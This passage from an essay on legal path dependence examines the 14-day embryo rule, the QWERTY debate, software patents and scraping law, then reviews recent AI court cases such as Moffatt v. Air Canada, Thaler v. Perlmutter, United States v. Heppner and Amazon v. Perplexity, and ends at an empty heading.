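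Britain made the 14-day limit law. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and its 1984 report also recommended 14 days. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the committee considered when an embryo might begin to feel pain and when it becomes a single individual. Before about 14 days an embryo can still split into twins. Then the *primitive streak* appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. The committee wanted to let some research go ahead while recognising how strongly people disagreed about it, and did not claim that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on that day.

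A limit set in days was also practical, because an inspector can check a laboratory's records against a number far more easily than against a principle such as respect for the embryo. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's remark that "everyone can count up to 14". The same convenience appeals to officials who write compute thresholds for AI models.

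The more immediate danger to researchers was a complete ban. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists who accepted the Warnock limit could offer worried legislators a firm boundary and ask in return for legal permission to work within it. Parliament agreed to this in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which prohibits keeping an embryo in the laboratory after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. A researcher who breaks the limit can go to prison.

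Researchers gave up almost nothing in this bargain, because nobody could then keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days, about eight days short of the limit. Opponents of research got a criminal prohibition, which would have been much harder to win if laboratories had already been working with three-week embryos. Researchers still could not keep embryos alive long enough to reach the limit when Parliament revised the Act in 2008, and Parliament kept it. Other countries adopted the same limit, and scientists came to cite it as proof that they accepted ethical boundaries.

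In 2016 teams at Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew human embryos close to the 14-day limit. The Nuffield Council writes that they reached 14 days, while Progress Educational Trust's *Proposal to extend 14-day limit on human embryo research* puts the Cambridge figure at up to 13. From then on, the law rather than the technology limited how long experiments could run. Tissue from miscarriages and terminations becomes available from about 28 days, so researchers can hardly observe the roughly two weeks of development after day 14. Some miscarriages, heart defects and cases of spina bifida may begin in that period.

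The first formal change came from a professional body, the International Society for Stem Cell Research. In 2016 it prohibited growing embryos beyond 14 days, and the Hastings Center records that it lifted the prohibition in 2021. The society set no new limit and left such work to case-by-case review. Its guidelines are not law, but journals and policymakers take notice of them, according to Courthouse News. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the group that wrote them, told The Independent that "we're definitely not giving the green light yet".

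The Royal Society of Canada published a sharp criticism of how the limit was removed. It argued that there was no good reason to remove the limit before asking the public, and that a fair debate might equally consider shortening the period. Countries without their own laws could also become havens for research that others forbid. The decision to remove the limit had no direct effect in Britain, where the limit is set by statute.

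The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended a 28-day limit for embryo research in November 2024. Its chief executive, Thompson, explained in *The Embryo and the Regulator* that scientists would have to justify each project beyond 14 days and keep embryos only as long as needed to answer their question. The Health Council of the Netherlands had recommended 28 days the year before.

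Some critics oppose all embryo research. Others think an extension is premature because scientists have been able to study the second week only since 2016 and still have much to learn from it. Thompson replied that research after 14 days would answer different questions, so scientists didn't need to exhaust the earlier period first. The Nuffield Council also cautions that an embryo grown in a dish for four weeks may not develop as it would in a womb. If so, the extra two weeks would be less useful than supporters expect.

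Another objection is that a limit may never have restrained scientists if they accept it while they cannot reach it and ask to move it once they can. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended extending the limit to 30 days, after a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, asked whether the rule had ever been a moral constraint and suggested that it had been "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She also noted that the public had heard about the benefits of an extension from the scientists who stood to gain from it, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated.

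Smajdor's history is sound, but the 14-day rule mattered even before it stopped any experiments, because it helped embryo research survive a hostile Parliament in the 1980s. It has stopped experiments since about 2016. Her argument is a stronger reason to doubt that a limit of 28 or 30 days would be final. Those numbers depend largely on when other tissue becomes available, and laboratories cannot yet routinely keep embryos alive that long, so scientists would again be accepting a limit some way beyond their current reach.

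Only Parliament can change the limit, as the HFEA acknowledges. Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that Thompson confirmed Parliament would have to remove or change the reference to the primitive streak as well as the number of days. The streak appears at around 14 days, so a 28-day limit that kept the old wording would make almost no difference.

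Parliament also faces a classification problem that the Warnock committee did not have. Scientists can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow *embryo models*, structures that imitate parts of early development. According to a policy page from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, these models fall outside the existing British rules. Treating them as embryos would bring them under the 14-day limit, and a similar legal interpretation in Australia has effectively halted research on them there. The Council wants Parliament to distinguish models from embryos in the Act and to ban implanting a model in a person or an animal.

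## How far the cases support the claim of lock-in

People remember the Zenith and Hush-A-Phone cases because lasting rules followed them. Few historians write about complaints that regulators dismissed, so a collection of famous cases cannot show how often small disputes matter. Ten disputes that shaped whole industries could be ten out of twenty or ten out of twenty thousand, and a reader could not tell which from those ten histories.

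Selection also distorts the individual histories. A historian who starts from a rule and works backwards will usually find some early quarrel, which then looks like the cause. Hugh Aitken guarded against this when he doubted that one state-court order could explain American radio law.

### The QWERTY dispute

Economists have argued about similar problems since 1990, mostly over the typewriter keyboard. David's claim that the industry chose the wrong system relied on comparisons with the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from the 1930s. He repeated a claim that retraining a typist on it paid for itself within ten days.

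Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. They traced most of the claims for the Dvorak keyboard to its inventor, August Dvorak, who had also supervised a much-cited Navy study that favoured it. Other experiments found that it had little or no advantage.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert, who defends path dependence, accepts that the experiments David cited were dubious and that switching would cost more than it gained. He still thinks QWERTY is somewhat inferior, citing an estimate of about 10%, while the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis preferred put the gap at 2% to 6% at most. David had argued that QWERTY won because typing schools taught touch typing on it first, and Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered this. They argued that makers of rival keyboards could have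 trained typists themselves, but did not show that any had.

In the latest contribution, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) defend the original QWERTY design, which Sholes meant to stop neighbouring typebars from jamming. They report that in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (about 145,000 words), letters on neighbouring typebars came together 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout, and they conclude that QWERTY was no accident.

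Sholes solved his own problem well, but later typewriters did not have that problem. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) explains that a "historical accident" need not involve carelessness. The people who made the early choices usually had sensible reasons but did not foresee what others would build on them. Remington's engineers did not imagine touch-typing manuals, and Wilkerson was deciding whether a company had committed a crime, not who should own the airwaves.

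### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees:

- **First-degree:** an early choice persists but does no harm.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- **Third-degree:** people ended up with the worse outcome although they had a feasible way to reach a better one.

Langlois (2009) explains in *QWERTY in the Long Run* that a third-degree outcome must be both regrettable afterwards and avoidable beforehand. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common, but argue that only the third is a market failure and that nobody has shown a convincing example of it.

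Liebowitz and Margolis start from a table of Arthur's in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and technology B only 4. B improves faster, so after 90 adoptions it is worth 31 and A only 19. In Arthur's model everyone still chooses A, because each buyer looks only at the present. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later, and that buyers who expected many others to follow would choose B from the start. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of people staying with an inferior product, which supports Liebowitz and Margolis.

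David thinks the third degree makes little sense, because rational people would soon make any change that left everyone better off after all the costs of switching. He adds that the early choice may have created those costs. He uses "lock-in" to mean a stable state that people leave only after an outside shock. One such shock was microwave transmission, which undermined the old regulation of American telephones.

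Puffert's strongest example of inefficiency is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. One study he cites found that replacing the wagons and related equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and the railways had to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both industries. These legal rights helped keep an inferior technology in use, although nobody has worked out whether changing them earlier would have been worth the cost.

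The critics' case is weaker for law than for markets because it depends on someone who can profit by supplying the better alternative. Nobody owns a better spectrum law, so nobody can profit by selling it to Congress. Liebowitz and Margolis concede this and are less confident that lock-in is rare where "law evolves from law". They do cite one encouraging study, in which Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein followed state statutes on limited liability companies. The states tended towards uniform provisions, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

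The robots.txt format is probably a first-degree case, since another simple text format would have worked about as well. The European definition of a GMO became a second-degree case when gene editing arrived, because its drafters could not have foreseen CRISPR in 1990. The best candidate for a third-degree case is free spectrum, which Congress kept for 34 years after Coase published an alternative.

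Even that depends on whether political opposition counts as a cost of reform. If it does, the difficulty of defeating the broadcasters may have left Congress with no feasible alternative. If it does not, many outdated statutes would qualify as third-degree. A similar scale by the legal scholar Mark Roe raises the same problem, because its middle grade is for a rule that is not the best but is not worth fixing.

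### The cases compared

*At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) proposes a more practical test. A historian should show that several stable outcomes were possible, and that whoever chose between them gave little weight to the consequences that matter now. The table applies the first part of this test to the historical cases, counting years from the early decision. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

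| Early decision | Stakes when decided | Years to codification or general adoption | Years to first major change | Evidence that another outcome was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zenith* (1926) | One station's hours; maximum fine of $500 | Under 1 (Radio Act) | 67 (auctions) | Weak on ownership; moderate on timing |
| *Hush-A-Phone* (1956) | A cup with about 40,000 in use in 1950 | 12 (*Carterfone*) | None for attachments | Weak: the FCC said it would have decided *Carterfone* the same way anyway |
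| Registration of programs (1964) | A few programs, two by a student | 16 (1980 amendment) | 28 (*Altai* narrowed the scope) | Moderate: chip layouts got a separate law |
| Asilomar precautions (1975) | Experiments in a small number of laboratories | 1 (NIH guidelines) | 3 (NIH relaxed them) | Weak for local committees, which research on people already had |
| *Chakrabarty* (1980) | A bacterium that never went on sale | 7 (extension to animals) | 32 (*Mayo*) | Strong: a 5–4 vote, and Canada later refused a patent on an animal |
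| 14-day limit (1984) | Experiments no laboratory could yet do | 6 (1990 Act) | None in British law | Strong: the Commons voted for a ban in 1985 |
| European GMO definition (1990) | Crops not yet on the market | 0 (a directive from the start) | 36 (2026 regulation) | Strong: the United States chose another framework |
| Robots.txt (1994) | Load on small servers | 28 to a formal standard; in wide use long before | None | Strong, but with little at stake in the choice of format |
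| Third-party cookies (1994) | A setting few users knew about | 17 (RFC 6265); in wide use long before | 9 (Safari) | Strong: Safari chose a different default |
| *Stratton Oakmont* (1995) | A $200 million claim, soon dropped | Under 1 (Section 230) | 23 (sex-trafficking exception) | Strong on wording: a narrower sentence would have reversed the ruling |
| *ProCD* (1996) | A $150 CD-ROM | 9 (last contrary decision in the sample) | None to the basic rule | Moderate: earlier decisions were evenly split |

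A rule can last a long time without being locked in. Galbraith and Kay note that some things seem stuck only because innovation is slow. The 14-day limit, for instance, has faced serious pressure only since about 2016. Free broadcast spectrum is better evidence of lock-in, because it survived more than twenty proposals to charge for frequencies. The table also shows that how long a rule lasts depends heavily on who can change it. NIH relaxed its precautions in three years because it could act alone, whereas the European GMO definition took 36 years to change.

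Crediting an early ruling with a lasting rule can mean that the ruling caused the rule, that it fixed the rule's form or timing, or that it recorded a result that was already likely. The evidence for causation is strongest in *Chakrabarty*, where a single vote decided whether Americans could patent living organisms under the ordinary patent statute. Canada's Supreme Court later refused a patent on the Harvard mouse, which shows that a limit on such patents could last, at least for animals. But the American ruling may have affected the law more than the industry.

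More of the cases affected the form or timing of the rules. The 1964 registrations probably affected the kind of protection software received, the Prodigy ruling affected the wording of Section 230, and *Zenith* affected the date of the Radio Act. The dispute between Hazlett and Twight over *Oak Leaves* remains unresolved.

The IETF's 2011 cookie standard clearly recorded an existing practice. *ProCD* may have reflected a trend more than it caused one, and in 1968 the FCC used a principle from *Hush-A-Phone* to support a change it already favoured.

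### Software patents

Some early rulings attracted just as much attention but settled little. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary format to another. It reasoned that the method had no real use except on a computer, so a patent would in practice have covered the mathematics itself. The Patent Office seemed to have won its argument that programs were not patentable.

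Nine years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr*, the Court voted five to four to allow a patent on a process for moulding rubber in which a computer kept recalculating when to open the press. The majority reasoned that the inventors were claiming a way of curing rubber, not the equation the computer used. Patent lawyers learned to describe software as part of a machine or an industrial process.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, then went much further. In *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998), it held that a system for managing pooled investment funds was eligible for a patent because the system's calculations produced a "useful, concrete and tangible result". A great deal of software and many business methods met that test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Patent-Eligible Subject Matter Reform*, the Federal Circuit's decisions of the 1990s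 meant that the eligibility rule rarely stopped a patent.

The Supreme Court reversed direction again starting in 2010. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it unanimously rejected patents on using a computer as an intermediary to reduce the risk that one side of a trade fails to pay. Courts must now ask whether a patent claims an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds something inventive beyond carrying out that idea on an ordinary computer.

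The law may change again. Vakil and Bui (2025) report in *Patent Ambiguity Persists After Justices Nix Eligibility Appeal* that the Supreme Court declined to revisit *Alice* in June 2025. The patent office's director supported a machine-learning patent in *Ex parte Desjardins*, according to the law firm Finnegan. The office did almost everything it could in 2025 to allow AI patents, but Vakil and Wray (2026) warn in *Patent Eligibility Faces Widening Gap Between USPTO, Courts* that the courts may not agree.

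Fifty-four years after *Benson*, the basic question of patent eligibility was still before Congress. A Senate bill would replace the judge-made exceptions with a list in the statute. A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) reports that the bill had its first hearing before the full Judiciary Committee on 14 July 2026. Witnesses disagreed about whether the law needed reform at all, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

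### Scraping as trespass

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people compare listings from many online auctions. Its crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, which made up roughly 1.5% of the requests eBay received. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal trial judge in California ordered the company to stop crawling eBay while the case continued. He relied on *trespass to chattels*, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. One crawler used little of eBay's capacity, but the judge feared that other crawlers would follow and together slow the servers. The companies settled in 2001, before an appeals court ruled.

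If other courts had accepted that reasoning, website owners might have gained something close to a property right against unwanted crawlers. California's highest court made that much less likely in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six batches of critical emails to up to 35,000 of the company's staff. The court held by four votes to three that this was not trespass, because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. It interpreted the *eBay* ruling as based on a threat to eBay's servers. A scraper that put little load on a site now had a good defence to a trespass claim.

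Website owners turned to other laws. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ Labs, which analysed public profiles for employers, to stop scraping those profiles, and threatened to use the federal law against computer hacking. HiQ sued first. The appeals court for the western states held in 2019, and again in 2022, that the hacking law probably did not cover public pages, though it noted that a site might still sue for trespass. The trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in December 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop scraping. LinkedIn won the dispute despite losing its main argument on appeal, and courts still had no single rule for scraping.

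### Why some rules persisted

Neither line of rulings led to *codification*. Congress added computer programs to the Copyright Act in 1980, but the patent statute does not mention software, so judges could widen or narrow the exceptions to patentability that they had created. No legislature adopted the *eBay* rule either, so a higher court could restrict it three years later. But rules can fail even when they are enacted, and last when they are not. The Supreme Court soon struck down the online indecency rules that Congress had passed with Section 230, while *ProCD* and robots.txt lasted without any statute.

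*Reliance* on a rule protects it less than one might expect. Companies paid for many software patents after *State Street*, but their investment did not stop the Court from restricting such patents in *Alice*, just as Myriad's had not saved its gene patents the year before. Reliance seems to protect a rule best when those who rely on it can appeal to a legislature, as broadcasters did, or control the setting themselves, as browser makers did. It also counts for more when, in Bell's terms, much other law rests on the rule.

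Most of the lasting rules had *a group that gained* from them and was stronger than its opponents. Broadcasters, modem makers, online platforms and software companies all defended rules that suited them. In the unsettled dispute over patents, powerful companies are on both sides. Drug companies often want broader eligibility, while large technology firms that face many patent suits tend to defend *Alice*. Scraping also divides companies, because search engines depend on it and many website owners want search engines to visit. This condition separates the lasting cases from the unsettled ones more clearly than the other three do, though the 14-day limit fits it only loosely because it was a bargain between opponents.

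Copying across borders made software copyright much harder to replace, because the TRIPS agreement turned a national choice into a treaty obligation. Software patents had no comparable support. The European Patent Convention of 1973 excludes computer programs "as such", and in 2005 the European Parliament rejected a directive on software patents by 648 votes to 14. But the American radio system lasted for decades although few countries copied it, so a rule can last without foreign support if it has strong defenders at home.

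Software patents and scraping are also famous, because the law on them kept changing. Comparing them with the lasting cases can suggest which conditions make a rule persist, but not how much each one contributes or how common it is.

### What a proper study would need

To test the claim of lock-in, a researcher would have to choose the disputes before knowing how they turned out. The sample could be every complaint about new equipment that reached the FCC in 1948, for example, or every trial-court opinion that applied an old law to a new device in a given year. People who did not know the outcomes would record the money at stake, the number of people affected and the court or agency involved. Others would then check whether, a fixed period after each dispute, such as thirty years, a statute had adopted the result, whether courts elsewhere had followed it and whether anyone had tried to overturn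 it.

The sample of disputes would have to be large, because if one small dispute in a hundred produced a lasting rule, a thousand would yield only about ten such rules. It should also include large disputes and late ones, to test whether small early decisions have unusual influence. To tell whether a decision caused the lasting rule or only recorded what would have happened anyway, the researcher could look at close votes and at courts that assign judges at random, where a different panel might well have decided the other way.

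The professors' count of decisions on terms inside the box partly tests the claim of lock-in, but they chose a question on which *ProCD* was already the leading case.

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the right design. The study scored each of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979 by how much importance officials gave it at the time, then compared the scores with the 1,723 cables that government historians later selected for the official record. Across the whole collection, the highest-scoring cables were only about four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-scoring ones.

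The researchers then trained a computer model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text, and tested it on those from 1979. At its best setting, the model picked out 200 cables, including 27 the historians had chosen. The officials' scores alone picked out 770, including 17 the historians had chosen. So some important documents could be recognised at the time, but most of the cables picked out were false alarms. The historians' choices also measure later interest, not effect, so a study of legal disputes would need to follow the rules themselves.

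## AI disputes now before courts and tribunals

A study of that kind for AI would start from a list of disputes compiled before their outcomes were known. Researchers have begun to compile such lists. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) describes one, AI on Trial, which contains 500 court and administrative cases from 39 countries and other jurisdictions. It includes only cases in which AI played a significant part. The legal profession (92 cases), intellectual property (56) and the use of AI by public authorities (49) together made up 39.4% of the total.

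Cases about the legal profession rose from 3 in 2021 to 32 in 2024, and Assunção found 28 more in the first months of 2025. In one, a Brazilian lawyer filed a petition citing 43 precedents that an AI model had invented. The count is high partly because judges see the mistakes that lawyers make with AI and write about them, whereas a job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application. The coding covers jurisdiction, court, issue and year, so a researcher would have to add the money at stake before testing whether small disputes have unusual influence.

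Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*, looked at a smaller set of major American cases, mostly in California and New York. They found the law most settled on discrimination, where employers answer for biased hiring software much as they would for a biased manager, and least settled on speech, privacy and authorship. State legislators introduced 1,080 AI bills in 2025 but did not pass most of them, leaving many questions to judges. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, see an advantage in this, because judge-made law can adapt and avoids locking in premature assumptions, but the long life of the judge-made *ProCD* rule is a reason to doubt that.

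Most of the disputes on these lists will matter only to the people involved. In the five that follow, the immediate stakes were small or personal, but the same question will come up wherever people use chatbots or AI agents.

### A chatbot's answer about a refund

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid full price both ways and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused a refund, although an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

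Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer and asked for C$880. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

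Rivers found the airline liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means that it owed its customer a duty of care, carelessly gave out wrong information, and caused a loss when the customer reasonably relied on it. He did not find that the chatbot had made a contract for the airline, although the case is often cited as showing that a company is bound by what its chatbot promises. The distinction made little difference to Moffatt, because the award came to roughly what the promised refund would have been. It would matter if a chatbot offered a car for a dollar and the dealer refused to hand it over, because the customer would have lost nothing by relying on the offer and would need to show that there was a contract.

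Rivers also did not decide whether small print can protect a company, because Air Canada said its terms excluded the claim but never submitted them. A Georgia trial court gave disclaimers considerable weight in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a public figure sued over a false ChatGPT answer about him. Chelle and Ahmad report that the judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings meant that readers could not reasonably take the answer as fact. The two results are compatible because OpenAI offers a general tool and warns people to check its output, while Air Canada put its chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its own fares.

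The tribunal is an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt can enforce the order through a court, but the reasoning doesn't bind other judges or tribunal members. The ruling has been influential mainly because lawyers and journalists made it the standard example of a company's responsibility for a chatbot. The province's Supreme Court can review the tribunal's decisions, as it did in *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025), but an airline has little reason to pay lawyers to overturn a C$812 award. An early ruling can therefore stand because too little money is at stake to make challenging it worthwhile.

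### A picture with no human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. In May 2019 he asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture it had generated, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the machine as the only author and himself as the owner, and he repeatedly confirmed that no human had contributed to the picture in the traditional sense. Like Banzhaf in 1964, he applied to get an answer to a general question.

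The Copyright Office refused Thaler's application, and he lost in two courts. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Act does not define "author", so she inferred the meaning from its other provisions. Under those provisions, an author can own property, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and certain rights can pass to the author's spouse or children. The Act also treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them. Millett did not make any one of these attributes a requirement, noting that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law stopped them from owning copyrights.

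Millett's other argument came from the Copyright Office's own history. In its report for the 1965 fiscal year, soon after it began registering programs, the Office wrote that computers were raising difficult questions of authorship. It thought the crucial one was whether a human had created the work, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". In 1973 it put a human-authorship rule in its manual. Congress kept the word "author" when it rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976, and Millett inferred that Congress had adopted the Office's reading.

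Software came under copyright law in much the same way, when congressional committees treated a doubtful registration practice as settled law. The inference is weak in both cases, since few members of Congress are likely to have read the Office's manual. Millett's argument from the text of the statute is stronger and would probably have been enough on its own.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Washington, D.C., but in practice it reaches further because the Copyright Office applies the same rule to applications nationwide. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That refusal sets no precedent, and the Court can still take up human authorship in a later case.

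Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, because someone who uses AI can usually name themselves as the author. Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the judges refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office.

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in a Colorado federal court, is about how much a person must contribute to be the author of an image made with AI. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won an art prize at a state fair. He compares Midjourney to a camera. The Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that Allen was claiming expression that Midjourney had created, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The camera comparison has some force, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer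 could be an author. But that photographer had posed his subject and arranged the scene, while Allen wrote instructions that Midjourney could have carried out in many different ways. Allen's question affects far more people than Thaler's, because hardly anyone wants to name a machine as the author.

### A defendant's exchanges with Claude

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him. He used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. A grand jury then charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home in November and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers asked the court to keep prosecutors from reading them.

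They relied on two protections. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. The *work product doctrine* covers material prepared for litigation. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) found that neither applied. He believed his ruling was the first in the country on the question.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought this alone defeated the claim of privilege. He added that the exchanges were not confidential, because under its privacy policy Anthropic collected what users typed, used it for training and could disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner's purpose was a closer question. He said he had wanted to prepare for talking to his lawyers, but they had not asked him to use Claude. Sending them the documents afterwards did not make the documents privileged. In a footnote,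 Rakoff wrote that Heppner had given up the privilege in any privileged information from his lawyers that he had typed into Claude.

Rakoff limited work-product protection to material that lawyers or their agents prepare, or that reveals a lawyer's thinking. He openly disagreed with another judge in the same courthouse, who had taken a broader view in 2021.

A federal court in Michigan had reached a different result a week earlier in *Warner*, a civil case, protecting the ChatGPT exchanges of a person who had no lawyer. The two rulings, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts, do not directly conflict. The federal work-product rule for civil cases expressly covers documents that a party prepares, and a person without a lawyer has to do a lawyer's work, whereas Heppner had lawyers but acted without them.

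Commentators disagree about whether Rakoff was right. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that it would deny the privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator. Courts have long extended the privilege to human interpreters who help a client talk to a lawyer, so a judge could probably make an exception for translation. The criticism is stronger against Rakoff's point about confidentiality. If a privacy policy that permits some disclosure ends the privilege, much of what clients write through ordinary email and cloud services could lose it too. He did not need that point to decide the case, and later judges could leave it out.

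Rakoff is a trial judge, so his ruling binds no other judge. He had set Heppner's trial for April 2026, and a defendant normally cannot appeal a ruling like this until convicted. Lawyers had to advise their clients before then. Rakoff had suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have counted as their agent. That remark was dicta, but Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) soon advised businesses to have lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters. It also warned that the reasoning could apply to some paid business services. Nobody yet knows whether a private tool or a stricter privacy policy would change the result. If a policy can decide the matter, AI companies could change what the privilege covers by rewriting their terms.

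### A shopping agent on a site that forbids it

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Perplexity did not label the assistant's visits as coming from an AI agent, so Amazon could not easily tell them from a customer's own.

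Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI assistant in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon could rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website could revoke another company's access even when users had shared their passwords with that company. No court had applied that rule to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a trial judge found the question close but ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

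That August, Smith (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Amazon would probably lose. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that Perplexity's assistant is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but they never communicated directly with Amazon's. *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because the judges had assumed without discussion that the defendant gained access.

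Smith also relied on the fact that the statute carries criminal penalties. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, as Wilkerson did in *Zenith*. If Perplexity was breaking the hacking law, its customers might be guilty of helping, and Smith doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people for shopping with a browser.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first appeals-court ruling on AI agents under the hacking law. The ruling binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where many technology companies are based. But the panel was reviewing a temporary order, and Smith limited the holding to the facts in the record, writing that the panel was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Others may still read the ruling broadly, as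 the FCC did with *Hush-A-Phone*, but the disclaimer makes it easier for a court to decide that it doesn't govern a case with different facts.

The ruling may affect how companies build agents. WSGR Data Advisor's lawyers recommend that developers avoid connecting their own servers directly to the sites their tools visit. A developer whose agent runs in the user's browser now has a good defence, while one whose agent runs on the developer's servers may not, even if both agents carry out the same request. Developers of genetically modified crops could likewise avoid the American rules by changing their technique.

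On 10 September the Ninth Circuit declined Amazon's request to reconsider the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, it may be able to argue that the ruling no longer applies, since Smith left open what would happen on a different record.

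Amazon had meanwhile begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Smith had noted that the ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms. LinkedIn won against hiQ this way after losing on the hacking law. But Amazon's customers agreed to its conditions, so to enforce them against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted them or had wrongly led customers to break them.

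Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that applications offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon also says agents weaken security and give customers a worse shopping experience. It has a commercial interest in the outcome too, because it launched its own AI agents in 2025. Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought an order against Perplexity would "impair consumer choice". Civil-liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

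The dispute resembles the one over the Hush-A-Phone, but Bell was a regulated monopoly, while Amazon can generally choose whom it deals with. A right to use one's own agent on a website would probably have to come from a legislature or from competition law.

### Chatbot output as speech or product

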